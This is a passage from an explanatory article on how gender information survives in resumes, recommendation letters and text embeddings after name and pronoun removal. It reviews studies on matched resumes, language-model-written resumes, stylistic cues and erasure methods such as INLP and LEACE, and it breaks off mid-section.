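The network that predicted occupations also gave heavy weight to the word "she" in the test biographies, although the word never appeared in its training biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained word vectors, which let a network respond to words that were absent from its own training data. Word substitution avoids this particular problem because it leaves "she" without a vector.

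Newer models have similar gaps on this data. In tests reported in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), the language model Llama 3.1 named the right occupation for 76% of women and 69% of men. The typical gap between women and men within an occupation (the root mean square) was 28.5 points. The test used a reduced version of the data, so chance differences in the rarer occupations could account for part of that figure.

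### Comparing people who do similar work

Balancing women and men within an occupation removes the occupation signal only if the categories are narrow enough. For *Professional Presentation and Projected Power* (2022), Yang, Njoto and colleagues collected about 1,800 resumes from American workers in 16 broad occupations. When each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the F-score for predicting gender fell from 0.72 to 0.66 with logistic regression and from 0.75 to 0.71 with RoBERTa, a large neural network. Random guessing scored about 0.5. Balancing also reduced the number of resumes from 1,503 to 1,118, so having less data may explain part of the fall.

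Within "education", men's resumes featured words such as "technology" and "lead", while women's featured "elementary" and "child". Yang and colleagues point out that women and men in the same broad occupation often do different jobs, and that women tend to hold lower ranks. Some of the remaining gender signal therefore still comes from occupation.

Parasurama and Sedoc controlled for work more closely. For each man among 709,000 resumes from applicants to eight American IT firms, they looked for a woman with the same level of degree, the same field of study and at most two years' difference in experience. The pair's skills also had to be similar. To measure this, they trained word2vec on the resumes, averaged the vectors of only the skills, job titles and job-related keywords in each one, and required a cosine of at least 0.7 between the two averages. This left 348,000 resumes, half of them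 from women.

They then removed gender information step by step. The last column compares only people who applied for the same job.

| Resumes | Removed | Gender classifier | AUC | AUC within a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Nothing | Weighted word counts | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Matched | Nothing | Weighted word counts | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Matched | Names and contact details | Weighted word counts | 0.78 | 0.76 |
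| Matched | Also gendered words | Weighted word counts | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Matched | Also hobbies | Weighted word counts | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Matched | The same | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Matching lowered the AUC by only 0.03, but this may understate how much occupation matters. Everyone in the sample had applied to an IT firm, so the range of jobs was already narrow. The matching was also imperfect. Averages of many word vectors tend to be similar, so resumes matched at a cosine of 0.7 may describe quite different jobs. Even in the matched resumes, the words that best predicted a woman included "receptionist", "secretarial" and "preschool", and those that best predicted a man included "forklift" and "mechanical".

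BigBird is a transformer designed for long documents, a neural network that reads each word in the context of the others. On the same text, it scored 0.07 higher than a model based on word counts. Removing names had lowered the score by the same amount. An engineer who tested the edited resumes with word counts alone would have underestimated how much the text still revealed about gender.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2022) emphasise in *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring* that the clues to gender also go well beyond words with an obvious gender. In the Emory University interview *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes?*, Parasurama gives the example of "married", which pointed to men in these resumes.

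### What removing more words costs

Parasurama and Sedoc next ranked words by how much masking each one changed BigBird's prediction. They then removed increasing numbers of the highest-ranked words from the test resumes.

| Words removed | AUC | AUC within a job |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

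With 40,000 words removed, BigBird did little better than chance. But the researchers didn't retrain it after each removal, so the leakage may be larger than they measured. For example, a classifier might rely on "receptionist" and ignore "switchboard" because the two words nearly always occur together. Deleting "receptionist" would remove the signal it uses, but a classifier trained on the edited resumes would learn to use "switchboard". The edited resumes are also missing so many words that they are unlike anything BigBird saw in training, which could lower its accuracy whether or not gender information remains.

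To measure how removing words affected screening, Parasurama and Sedoc trained a second BigBird model to predict from a resume and a job's details whether the applicant got a callback. This model did as well as before until the gender classifier's AUC had fallen to about 0.7, which took between 10,000 and 20,000 removed words. Removing more words made its predictions worse, and they were useless once gender was almost completely hidden. Parasurama and Sedoc conclude that nobody can hide gender completely from a screening program without making its predictions much worse.

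Their experiment supports this only in part. They apparently didn't retrain the screening model either, and a new one might have coped better with the missing words. Deleting 40,000 words could therefore harm the model's predictions less than they found, and the benefit could also be smaller. The result below that threshold is more useful in practice, because an employer could remove thousands of revealing words before the screening model got any worse at predicting callbacks. But accurate callback predictions may not identify the best candidates, since past recruiters may have favored men.

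### Why 0.68 and 0.94 are not comparable

Parasurama and Sedoc got an AUC of 0.68 for American resumes using averaged word2vec vectors (0.67 after hard debiasing), far below the 0.94 for the Dutch resumes. This difference does not show that American resumes reveal less about gender, or that the American vectors were fairer.

| | American resumes, 0.68 | Dutch resumes, 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of work | Applicants to IT firms, women and men matched on skills, degree and experience | 21 industry groups, no matching |
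| Removed from the text | Names, contact details, gendered words and hobbies | Names, contact details and dates |
| Word vectors | Ready-made, trained on Google News | Trained on 12 million Dutch vacancies |
| Gender labels | Stated by the applicants | Inferred from first names |

The range of work is probably the main reason the Dutch figure is higher. In the Dutch data, the choice of industry groups alone might give an AUC of over 0.8, while the American study matched women with men to remove such differences. The Dutch resumes also kept their gendered words, which may include job titles with a female form, such as "secretaresse". The labels are unlikely to explain the difference, because random errors in them would lower the Dutch figure.

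The choice of vectors also affects how well gender can be predicted. BigBird reached 0.82 on the same American text that gave 0.68 with averaged vectors, so the resumes contained gender information that the averages lost or that logistic regression couldn't extract from them. Vectors trained on job vacancies should represent skills and job titles better than vectors trained on news, which would improve matching but also make gender easier to predict.

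Rus and colleagues noted that their 0.94 was higher than the AUC of 0.81 in a related paper by Parasurama and Sedoc. That comparison has much the same problem. A fairer one would match the Dutch women and men on industry and skills, delete their gendered words and hobbies, and retrain the classifier.

### How language models infer gender from occupation

Language models also associate jobs with gender. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They had four versions of the model write 9,600 stories about fictional workers, giving them only an occupation and whether the person had a degree. A second model labelled the main character's gender. Its labels were right 90.5% of the time on stories where the researchers knew the intended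 gender.

The table gives the odds that the character was a woman, relative to the odds for an artist. The last column converts these ratios to percentages under the invented assumption that half of the artists were women.

| Occupation | Odds relative to an artist | Women, if half of artists were women |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 8.21 | 89% |
| Nurse | 7.40 | 88% |
| Doctor | 1.10 | 52% |
| Engineer | 0.23 | 19% |
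| Programmer | 0.14 | 12% |
| Mechanic | 0.016 | 2% |
| Carpenter | 0.006 | 1% |

The first version had only learned to predict text. The later ones had further training on instructions, on preferred answers and on tasks with checkable results. Each stage made female characters more common, and by the last one the odds that a character was a woman were 3.14 times those in the first version. Carpenters were still nearly always men. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, women were more common in the stories than in American labour statistics. The study covered 15 occupations and one fairly small model, and larger models may behave differently.

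The association probably starts in the training text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched the training data of an earlier OLMo model for sentences that contained both a gendered word and one of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. On average, an occupation was 25 percentage points away from an even split in the data and 35 points away in text written by the untuned model, so the model exaggerated the imbalance. Replacing gendered words would remove the co-occurrences they counted. They didn't train a model on neutral text, so how much of the association a model would still learn from other words is unknown.

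Models make the same inference about the people who use them. In *DAIQ* (2025), language models guessed the gender of the person asking a question, and they associated women with nursing and caregiving and men with investment and software. They do much worse when a text offers few such clues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models identified gender from anonymised resumes with an F-score of 0.472, about chance level, until the researchers added details such as leisure activities.

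## Interests, wording and style as carriers of gender

Two applicants with the same job history can still differ in ways that reveal gender. Suppose a nurse lists netball as a hobby, a former manager's reference calls the nurse "delightful", and the nurse's cover letter uses "with" unusually often. These signals come from the nurse's interests, someone else's choice of words, and the nurse's own writing style. Word substitution leaves all three in place because none of them is a gendered word. They differ a good deal in strength and in how much of each remains in an average of word vectors.

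### Hobbies and volunteering

For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, researchers in Singapore used a language model to write a resume without a name for each of 100 real job advertisements. They then made 40 versions of each resume by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to represent women and men from four ethnic groups, with five lists for each combination. One version for a Chinese man lists the Robotics Club, volunteer electronics repair and building custom PCs. A version for a Chinese woman with the same qualifications lists the Art Club, painting children's faces at carnivals and making pottery.

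The researchers asked language models to infer each candidate's gender, and varied how many kinds of detail the resume contained. They scored the answers with the macro F1, which averages the F-scores for women and men. With precision $P$ (the share of people labelled as one gender who have that gender) and recall $R$ (the share of people of that gender whom the model labels correctly), the F-score is

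$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Details in the resume | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.472 | 0.237 |
| Languages | 0.474 | 0.246 |
| Languages, activities | 0.774 | 0.579 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.861 | 0.676 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.980 | 0.911 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5, but the models could score lower by answering "Unsure". They could infer ethnicity from languages but almost nothing about gender, which they inferred from the leisure details. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose most when activities were added, but these were the first leisure details, added when the score had the most room to rise. Hobbies were added last and still closed most of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

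The researchers planted these details using lists based on common stereotypes, and their prompt told the models to guess "based on stereotypes". A high score therefore shows that the models recognise these stereotypes, but not how often real women and men list such things. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to subtler details in real resumes.

Real applicants are also less consistent. In most of the planted lists, the leisure details all point to the same gender, but a real woman might bake and also build PCs. Suppose a resume has three details, each of which independently points to the right gender two times out of three. Going with the majority would be right

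$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^3+3\left(\tfrac23\right)^2\left(\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac{20}{27}\approx74\%$$

of the time. Several weak clues do combine into a stronger one, but the result is far from the near-perfect scores for the planted lists.

The 4,000 versions contain only 40 different lists, each repeated in 100 resumes, so the test covers fewer distinct cases than its size suggests. At least five of the lists include an ordinary gendered word, as in "Girl Guides", "boys' club" and soccer clinics for "underprivileged girls". A good substitution list would catch these words, although it might turn "Girl Guides" into "person Guides", which reveals gender just as clearly.

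Thirty-two working professionals in Singapore tried the same task and got an F1 of 0.96 when they saw all the details. That score apparently excludes the 22.5% of cases in which they said they couldn't tell, since counting those as misses would cap it at about 0.87. So people also recognise the stereotypes, though these participants were often unwilling to guess.

When Parasurama and Sedoc removed hobbies from real American resumes, the AUC hardly changed, perhaps because few applicants listed any. The Singaporean scores are therefore closer to an upper limit, for applicants who fit the stereotypes, than to an estimate of what a typical resume reveals about gender.

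Words about hobbies have a small but not negligible effect on an average of word vectors. Twelve such words make up 4% of a 300-word resume. If each has a projection of 0.2 on the gender direction, together they add 0.008 to the resume's gender score, about half as much as the hundred job-related words in the earlier invented example. A substitution list would leave all twelve unchanged.

### How referees describe applicants

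A recommendation letter describes an applicant in someone else's words. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anesthesiology training program, 2,787 for women and 6,205 for men. All the applicants wanted the same job, so the job could not reveal their gender.

The researchers replaced the applicants' names with placeholders and converted male words to their female counterparts, so "he" became "she" and "father" became "mother". They used female forms rather than neutral ones because a word like "they" could have made the letters ungrammatical. They then trained language models to predict the applicant's gender. In the table, macro recall is the average of the share of women and the share of men whom the model labelled correctly.

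| Model and letters | Accuracy | Macro recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, original words | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| DistilBERT, female forms | 0.633 | 0.573 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa, female forms | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.553 |
| Llama 2, female forms | 0.612 | 0.563 | 0.561 |
| Llama 2, female forms, more words removed | 0.690 | 0.500 | 0.408 |
| Always answering "male" | 0.690 | 0.500 | 0.408 |

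DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, was almost never wrong about the original letters. After the conversion, its accuracy was 63%, below the 69% it would have got by always answering "male". (The paper's abstract gives "up to 68%", but its tables show no more than 63% at this stage.) Alexander and colleagues overstate the result when they describe 63% as well above chance.

Macro recall is a better measure here because always giving the same answer scores exactly 0.5. DistilBERT scored 0.573, recognising 40% of the women but also labelling 26% of the men as women. With about 900 test letters, the standard error is roughly 0.017, so the remaining gender signal is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. If the model's scores for women and men follow bell curves of equal width, this performance corresponds to an AUC of about 0.61.

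It may be even weaker than that. Applicants to such programs usually submit several letters, and the researchers randomly split the letters into training and test sets. If letters about the same person ended up in both sets, a model could have recognised a research project or a home town instead of a pattern that separates women from men.

To find the words responsible, the researchers used SHAP, which estimates how much each word in a text changes a model's prediction. They also compared weighted word counts in the letters for women and for men. The SHAP words for women included "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children", and those for men included "respectful", "humble", "military" and "combat". For each method, the researchers masked the top ten nouns, top ten verbs and top ten adjectives for each gender, about 60 words per method, and retrained the models.

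Llama 2 then had by far the largest fall in macro F1, from 0.561 to 0.408 with the SHAP words removed. But its scores are exactly those of a model that always answers "male". Such a model has an F-score of 0 for women, and for men it has a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 1, so its macro F1 is

$$\frac12\left(0+\frac{2\times0.69\times1}{0.69+1}\right)\approx0.408$$

Removing several dozen words from the letters had little measurable effect on DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which could still distinguish women from men. DistilBERT's macro recall fell by less than one standard error, to 0.56, and RoBERTa's rose from 0.55 to 0.57. Llama 2 could no longer distinguish women from men on the same letters, but this doesn't prove that the signal was gone.

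It is also hard to say which words carried the signal. "Leadership", "research" and "support" were more typical of the letters for women. Yet when the researchers masked these words one at a time in a selected group of letters, DistilBERT's prediction changed from "male" to "female" more often than the reverse, so the words had seemed to push it towards "male". A word's effect on such a model depends on the words around it, so a list of single words describes the model poorly.

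Much of the signal may come from what the letters are about rather than how they praise people. Alexander and colleagues sorted the letters' sentences into 251 topics and trained a classifier using only which topics each letter mentioned. Its macro recall was 0.56, close to DistilBERT's 0.573 with the full text. "Military" and "children" probably refer to facts about an applicant's life, and so does "humanitarian" if the applicant did relief work. "Delightful" and "humble" are more likely to reflect a difference in how referees describe women and men, but the study doesn't measure how much those words contribute on their own.

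### German resumes that differ only in the name

Leininger and colleagues kept the facts the same and varied only the name. They combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, 20 women's and 20 men's, with German and Turkish names split evenly in each group. A language model wrote a resume for each of the 1,200 combinations. Since every profile was paired with as many women's names as men's, any systematic difference between the two sets of resumes must come from the model's response to the names.

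The researchers then deleted the names and neutralised gendered nouns. "Beraterin" (female consultant) became "Berater" (consultant), while "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" (male and female specialist) both became the joint token "Fach-mann/-frau". They trained a classifier on weighted word counts from 24 of the profiles, tested it on the other six, and repeated this with 30 different splits. The last two columns of the table list the words the classifier used in all 30 splits.

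| Model that wrote the resumes | AUC | Accuracy | Sign of a woman's name | Sign of a man's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.900 | 82.5% | Fachkraft | Fach-mann/-frau |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 87.7% | Fachkraft | Profi |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.754 | 67.0% | Fachkraft | Sport, ergebnisorientiert (results-oriented) |

Two other sizes of Qwen, and a different sampling setting for this one, gave AUCs between 0.65 and 0.70. The same procedure barely distinguished German from Turkish names, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, so it doesn't produce a strong signal in every comparison.

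Leininger and colleagues used standard word lists to check whether the models described men as more assertive or women as warmer, and found no consistent difference overall. Most of the gender signal came from a few words. For GPT-4o-mini, the classifier used only about five words on average to reach an AUC of 0.90.

These results describe how language models write, not how German women and men do. They matter for real applicants who use a model to write their resumes, and the researchers suggest that these applicants leave their names out of the prompt.

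### How a neutral replacement becomes a marker

"Fachkraft" also means "specialist", and German speakers use it for women and men alike. It became a sign of a woman because the models chose it more often for women's names. GPT-4o-mini seems to have called many of the men "Fachmann" but most of the women "Fachkraft", not "Fachfrau". Suppose each gender has 100 resumes, with these invented counts:

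| Word in the resume | Women's resumes | Men's resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fachfrau | 5 | 0 |
| Fachmann | 0 | 60 |
| Fachkraft | 65 | 10 |

Merging "Fachfrau" and "Fachmann" puts "Fach-mann/-frau" in 5 women's resumes and 60 men's. The token includes both gendered forms, but a resume that contains it has a 92% chance of being a man's. "Fachkraft" is already neutral, so the neutralisation doesn't change it, and a resume that contains it has an 87% chance of being a woman's. If the program replaced all three words with "Fachkraft", the word would appear in 70 women's resumes and 70 men's, and would no longer indicate gender.

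Replacing several words with one token hides gender only if the words' combined frequency is the same in women's and men's texts. An engineer can check this by counting each replacement token in documents by or about people of known gender. In the recommendation letters, the conversion turned "men" into "women", but "women" was still among the words that pointed to a female applicant. This is weak evidence, because masking the word changed the prediction for only two letters.

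Adding "Fachkraft" to the list would not have solved the problem for Gemini, which tended to use "Profi" (professional) for men. No list of gendered words would include "Profi", and other synonyms could become markers in the same way. Leininger and colleagues didn't merge these words and retrain the classifier, so it is unknown how much of the 0.90 or 0.915 depends on them.

Averaging word vectors would probably weaken this kind of marker. Weighted word counts treat "Fachkraft" and "Fach-mann/-frau" as unrelated, while word2vec would tend to give them similar vectors, so swapping one for the other would hardly change the average.

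### Gender in an author's style

Style is how texts still differ when they have the same topic, facts and gendered words. Researchers often measure it with function words, such as "the", "with" and "not", which mark grammatical relations and carry little information about the topic.

Koppel, Argamon and Shimoni studied 566 British texts in *Automatically Categorizing Written Texts by Author Gender* (2002). The texts were mostly books, averaging about 34,000 words, and each genre had equal numbers of women and men. A classifier given only the frequencies of 405 function words identified the author's gender 73.7% of the time. Using sequences of parts of speech, such as preposition–article–noun, it was right 70.5% of the time, and using both, 77.3%. The table gives some of the differences between women's and men's texts, in occurrences per 10,000 words. The last row is the sum of the two rows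 above it.

| Word | Fiction, men | Fiction, women | Nonfiction, men | Nonfiction, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 520 | 418 | 611 | 614 |
| with | 58.6 | 66.5 | 56.9 | 67.8 |
| and | 234 | 249 | 242 | 287 |
| he | 145 | 135 | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| she | 67 | 139 | 8.7 | 21.5 |
| he or she | 212 | 274 | 56.2 | 69.6 |

Men used "the" much more than women in fiction but not in nonfiction. When Koppel and colleagues trained the classifier on fiction and tested it on nonfiction, or the reverse, it did little better than guessing. If women had a typical style across both genres, the classifier should have done better. Some cues also depend on the subject, since an author who writes about women will use "she" more.

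Other research raises similar doubts. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, cites work showing that some supposed gender patterns in function words reflect genre conventions. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), another survey, describes a study by Gianfortoni, Adamson and Rosé of a well-known collection of blogs. Features that had predicted the bloggers' gender no longer did so once the researchers controlled for occupation. The same survey reports that people use more gender-specific language when talking to someone of their own gender, so style also varies with the audience.

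*Gender Attribution* (Sarawgi, Gajulapalli and Choi, 2011) controlled for topic more strictly. The researchers collected 280 blog articles, 20 by women and 20 by men on each of seven topics, and matched them within topics, so a woman's article about a television show had a counterpart by a man about the same show. They kept about 450 words of each article, not much more than a resume. They also tested classifiers on a topic missing from the training data, and on 200 scientific papers by ten authors after training only on blogs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

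| What the classifier uses | Same topics | New topic | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 64.1% | 59.0% | 47.5% |
| Which words occur, in any order | 65.8% | 55.9% | 61.5% |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 66.1% | 61.3% | 50.0% |
| Pairs of adjacent letters | 71.3% | 68.3% | 51.0% |

A modest gender signal remains in the blogs after this matching. The standard error is nearly three percentage points, so the first three methods may be equally good on familiar topics. The papers provide weaker evidence because one author's habits affect 20 of them. In *Too good to be true?* (2020), parts of speech gave 64% accuracy for non-abusive writing, close to the blog results, and 70% for abusive writing.

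A style that sounds feminine may not identify the writer as a woman. For *Feels Feminine to Me* (Chen, Falk and colleagues, 2025), 130 people rated 510 short texts on a scale from very feminine to very masculine. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Emotional words and function words both affected the ratings. Chen and colleagues criticise research that treats such impressions as evidence of the writer's identity. Because raters disagree so often, an employer also can't check for leakage by asking a few people whether a resume sounds feminine.

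### What an average of word vectors keeps of style

Because an average of word vectors ignores word order, it loses much of an author's style. If word $w$ occurs $n_w$ times in a text of $n$ words, the document vector is $d=\sum_w (n_w/n)\,v_w$. A linear classifier multiplies $d$ by a list of 300 learned weights, $a$, which gives

$$a\cdot d=\sum_w\frac{n_w}{n}\,(a\cdot v_w)$$

This is the same as counting words and giving each word $w$ the weight $a\cdot v_w$, except that words with similar vectors must get similar weights. The closest comparison in the results of Sarawgi and colleagues is therefore the classifier that ignored word order, which scored 65.8% on familiar topics and 55.9% on a new one. These figures are only a rough limit, because with so few training texts, forcing similar words to have similar weights could reduce overfitting and improve accuracy.

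Averaging word vectors can lose substantial information. On the British nonfiction, function words alone gave an accuracy of 68.5%, and adding parts of speech raised it to 82.6%. An average keeps some of that grammatical information, because nouns and prepositions tend to have different vectors, but it loses the sequences. *Authorship Attribution through Function Word Adjacency Networks* (2014) recorded which function words tend to follow which. These patterns identified authors better than word frequencies did, and they also predicted gender to some extent. An average can't preserve them, because two texts with the same words in a different order have the same average. Spelling and punctuation habits mostly disappear as well. A transformer such as BigBird uses word order, which may be one reason it found more gender information in the American resumes than word counts did.

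Resumes are also too short for small differences in word frequency to show reliably. In the British nonfiction, men used "with" 57 times per 10,000 words and women used it 68 times. Given the variation among authors, and assuming normal distributions, this difference alone would give an AUC of about 0.69 in texts of 34,000 words. In a 300-word text, the expected counts are 1.7 and 2.0, and random variation lowers the AUC to about 0.56. The AUC is probably even lower for resumes, because they often consist of lists and fragments with few function words. Leininger and colleagues deleted function words before analysing the text, as some programs do, and this removes the cue completely.

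Word substitution removes part of one strong cue, the pronoun "she", which the British women used more than twice as often as the men. But the women also used "he" and "she" combined more often, so if a program replaced both pronouns with he_she, that token would be 29% more common in the women's fiction than in the men's, and 24% more common in their nonfiction.

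## Stronger removal methods, and whether removal makes decisions fairer

Word substitution is a convenient baseline because it needs only a word list. The more complex methods also need gender labels, which record whether each word leans male or female, or whether each resume came from a woman or a man. To justify the extra work, these methods should remove gender information that word substitution leaves behind, without making the vectors much less useful.

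The adversarial network in the Dutch resume study was one such method. Most of the others edit finished vectors, as hard debiasing does, but they use labelled examples instead of pairs such as "he" and "she" to find what to remove.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed training a gender classifier, removing what it uses, and repeating this until no classifier of that type succeeds:

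1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights form a vector $w$, which is then scaled to length 1.
2. Remove the component along $w$ from every vector: $x'=x-(x\cdot w)\,w$. Now $x'\cdot w=0$ for every vector, so this classifier can no longer tell women from men.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors. It has to use other directions.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always choosing the larger class.

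The vectors with $x\cdot w=0$ form the nullspace of the classifier, which is why the method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

In a test on GloVe vectors, the researchers labeled each word by its projection on the he–she direction. Removing ten directions found by INLP lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting these labels to 54.4%. Removing ten directions defined by gendered word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%, so the learned directions captured gender information that the pairs missed. The researchers then ran 35 rounds of INLP and repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests.

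| Test | Before | After 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, accuracy | 100% | 49.3% |
| Match between clusters and gender (V-measure) | 100% | 0.31% |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 |

The first two measures no longer detected gender in the vectors. But a neural network with one hidden layer still classified the words by gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the neighbours of a profession still largely reflected its original gender association. The accuracy depends heavily on the type of classifier, since the one that Gonen and Goldberg had used, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on these vectors.

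Ravfogel and colleagues also applied INLP to the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues. In each round, they trained the gender classifier on people from a single profession, so that it could not infer gender from profession. The gap in the table is the root mean square of the gaps in true positive rate across professions.

| Input | Profession accuracy, before → after | Gap, before → after |
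|---|---|---|
| Which words occur | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| fastText word vectors | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |

The gap fell by about half for both kinds of vectors, but accuracy also fell by five or six points. Part of that loss probably comes from the number of rounds. Each round removes one dimension, so the 300 rounds for BERT removed up to 300 of its 768 dimensions.

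### LEACE and equal averages

So many rounds may be unnecessary. Suppose the average vectors for women and men differ by $(1,1)$, but the second number is so noisy that the classifier relies almost entirely on the first. INLP removes the first direction and leaves a difference of about $(0,1)$, which the next classifier can use. Removing the direction $(1,1)$ instead makes the averages equal in one step. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues found that a single projection of this kind hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

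Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, if and only if every class has the same average vector. Convex loss functions include the logistic loss that most linear classifiers minimise.

The proof starts from the score $a\cdot x+b$ that a linear classifier gives a person. The average score for women is $a\cdot m_{\text{women}}+b$, where $m_{\text{women}}$ is women's average vector. If men have the same average vector, they also have the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing everyone's score with their group's average never increases the expected loss. Here that gives everyone the same score, so a constant guess is at least as good as the classifier. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, giving a little weight to the direction between them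 lowers the logistic loss below that of the best constant guess.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the linear edit that does so while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. For two classes it simplifies to

$$x'=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two average vectors, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. The formula subtracts a multiple of $\delta$ from each vector, so it removes one dimension, not 300.

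On BERT vectors of the biographies, LEACE reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to chance, while profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women's and men's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, so about two thirds of the improvement disappeared. Anyone who uses "debiased" vectors will normally train a new classifier on them, so 0.158 is the more relevant figure.

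### How a nonlinear classifier can still succeed

An example with four invented people shows what equal averages can hide. Each person has a vector in which the first number represents their job (1 for nurse, −1 for engineer) and the second represents a habit of wording.

| Person | Vector | Sum of the numbers, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Man, nurse | (1, −1) | 0 |
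| Woman, engineer | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| Man, engineer | (−1, 1) | 0 |

The average is (0, 0) for both genders, so LEACE would change nothing. Logistic regression would give both numbers a weight of zero. Yet the last column separates women from men perfectly, and a neural network with two hidden units can compute it. (A line drawn by hand could also get three of the four people right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns expected loss and not accuracy.)

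Even a linear classifier can predict gender if it sees only the nurses, because the second number is then enough to identify it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this conditional leakage and proves that some of it is unavoidable when jobs are unevenly divided between the genders, unless the vectors lose their linear information about jobs.

To see why, let $p_w$ and $p_m$ be the shares of women and men who are nurses, with everyone else an engineer. Suppose an edit makes women's and men's average vectors equal within each job, at $m_{\text{nurse}}$ and $m_{\text{engineer}}$. The overall averages then differ by

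$$m_{\text{women}}-m_{\text{men}}=(p_w-p_m)\,(m_{\text{nurse}}-m_{\text{engineer}})$$

If more women than men are nurses, this is zero only when nurses and engineers have the same average vector, in which case a linear job matcher could not tell them apart. So a developer has to choose between hiding gender overall and hiding it among people with the same job. He and colleagues tested LEACE on vectors of chest X-rays, not text. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the vectors still contained information about whether a patient had a chest tube. For a recruiter comparing nurses with other nurses, gender information that remains within a job is the more serious problem.

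### Information that survives adversarial training

Gender information can remain in vectors even when an adversary can no longer predict gender from them. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a neural network to turn tweets into vectors for a simple task, such as predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, while using an adversary to hide a personal attribute of the tweet's author. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which was chance level because the data were balanced.

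The researchers then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the finished vectors.

| Task | Hidden attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age (under 35 or not) | 59.4% | 57.3% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |

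For gender, adversarial training had removed less than a fifth of the advantage over guessing. A larger adversary, a heavier penalty or several adversaries at once reduced the leakage, but none eliminated it. With five adversaries, the new classifier still identified gender 54.1% of the time. The gender data came from only 436 Twitter users, so the classifier may have learned some individuals' habits instead of a general difference between women and men.

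### Nonlinear erasure in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods also try to hide gender information from nonlinear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reduces the vectors to fewer dimensions so that the distributions for women and men overlap, not just their averages. Always guessing "man" would be right for about 54% of the biographies.

| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
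|---|---|---|
| 200 | 56.8% | 68.5% |
| 150 | 55.6% | 65.9% |
| 100 | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| 50 | 54.0% | 54.2% |

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier methods with several nonlinear classifiers and counted the most accurate classifier's result. On the biographies, even the most effective earlier method left gender accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the setup. The paper's own method, Obliviator, changes the vectors gradually and gets close to chance, but removing the last three points of gender accuracy lowered profession accuracy by 14 points. Obliviator loses less profession information on vectors from newer language models such as DeepSeek's, so the loss depends partly on how a model arranges its information.

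The best result so far on BERT vectors comes from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train one network to compress each vector and a second to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Because the second network receives the gender separately, the compressed vector doesn't need to contain it. A penalty discourages any remaining dependence on gender:

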